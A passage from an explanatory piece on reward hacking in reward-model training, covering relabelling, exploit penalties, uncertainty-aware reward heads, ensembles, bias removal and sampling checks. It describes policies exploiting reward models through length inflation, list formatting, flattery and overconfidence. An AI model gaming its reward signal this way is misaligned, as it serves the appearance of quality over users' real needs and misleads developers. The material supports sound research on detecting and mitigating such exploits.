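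Labelling the policy's own behaviour, the obvious approach for reward models, has had disappointing results. Tien and colleagues collected ten recordings from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old data, retrained the reward model, and repeated this 50 times. Test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), retraining a reward model on exploits found during training didn't stop a counselling or creative-writing policy from exploiting it. Adding explicit penalties for those exploits as they appeared allowed longer training and gave better answers. Another option is to ask people why they chose an answer, as *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) does, since a sentence about the cup would immediately rule out the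 raised arm.

### Heads that report uncertainty

A reward head can give a range of scores instead of a single one, based on disagreement within an ensemble of heads or, as in Bayesian REX, a distribution over the head's weights. The developer can then lower the reward for answers with uncertain scores. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), earlier work with Bayesian reward models reduced over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling.

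The range can mislead because it depends on the same features as the score. In the cup example, a standard Bayesian head on the first encoder would put the shelved cup 3.75 points below the empty gripper, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. This estimate would be wrong despite its small standard deviation, because a small cup feature makes a large cup reward improbable under the head's prior. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several methods of estimating uncertainty and found that the network's size and starting point affected the quality of the estimates more than the choice of method did.

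Ensembles of reward models do better when their members come from different pretraining runs. In tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, best-of-64 summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and five from different runs raised it to 90%. But pretraining a network five times takes a lot of compute, and some errors survived because all five members had learned to reward the same features. After reinforcement learning against the more varied ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data, and summaries had doubled in length.

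### What a small labelled set can still correct

A few hundred labels can correct a bias that the developer has already identified, if the network represents it simply. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found that they still favoured length, flattery, overconfidence, the styles of particular models and certain answer positions. Some of these biases correspond to a single direction in the network's features, and removing that direction took very few labels and didn't make the reward worse overall. Other biases were hard to remove this way.

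Accuracy on held-out labels is a poor way to check whether a correction has worked. The reward model for counselling and creative writing scored 78.5% on its test set before retraining and 78.6% after, and the exploits were not apparent from either figure. Overall success rates can also be misleading. In the robot experiments of *CriticHack* (2026), the policy's success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common.

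Inspecting the trained policy's outputs is more informative. Counting lists or measuring length before and after training would have exposed the changes that the ensemble missed. A second reward model can serve as a check, but it should come from a different base network, even if the reward model used for training works best when it shares the policy's base network. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) suggests monitoring the policy's internal vectors, which looked different for eight over-optimised answers than for eight normal ones. That sample is very small, and someone had to recognise the over-optimised answers first.

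A developer with 500 labels should therefore save some to check the finished policy's outputs. If 5% of those outputs have a new flaw, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. This works only for flaws that a rater can recognise in a single output. A slight preference for agency over communion across thousands of answers wouldn't look wrong in any one of them. Researchers found that preference only by comparing reward models built on different base models.
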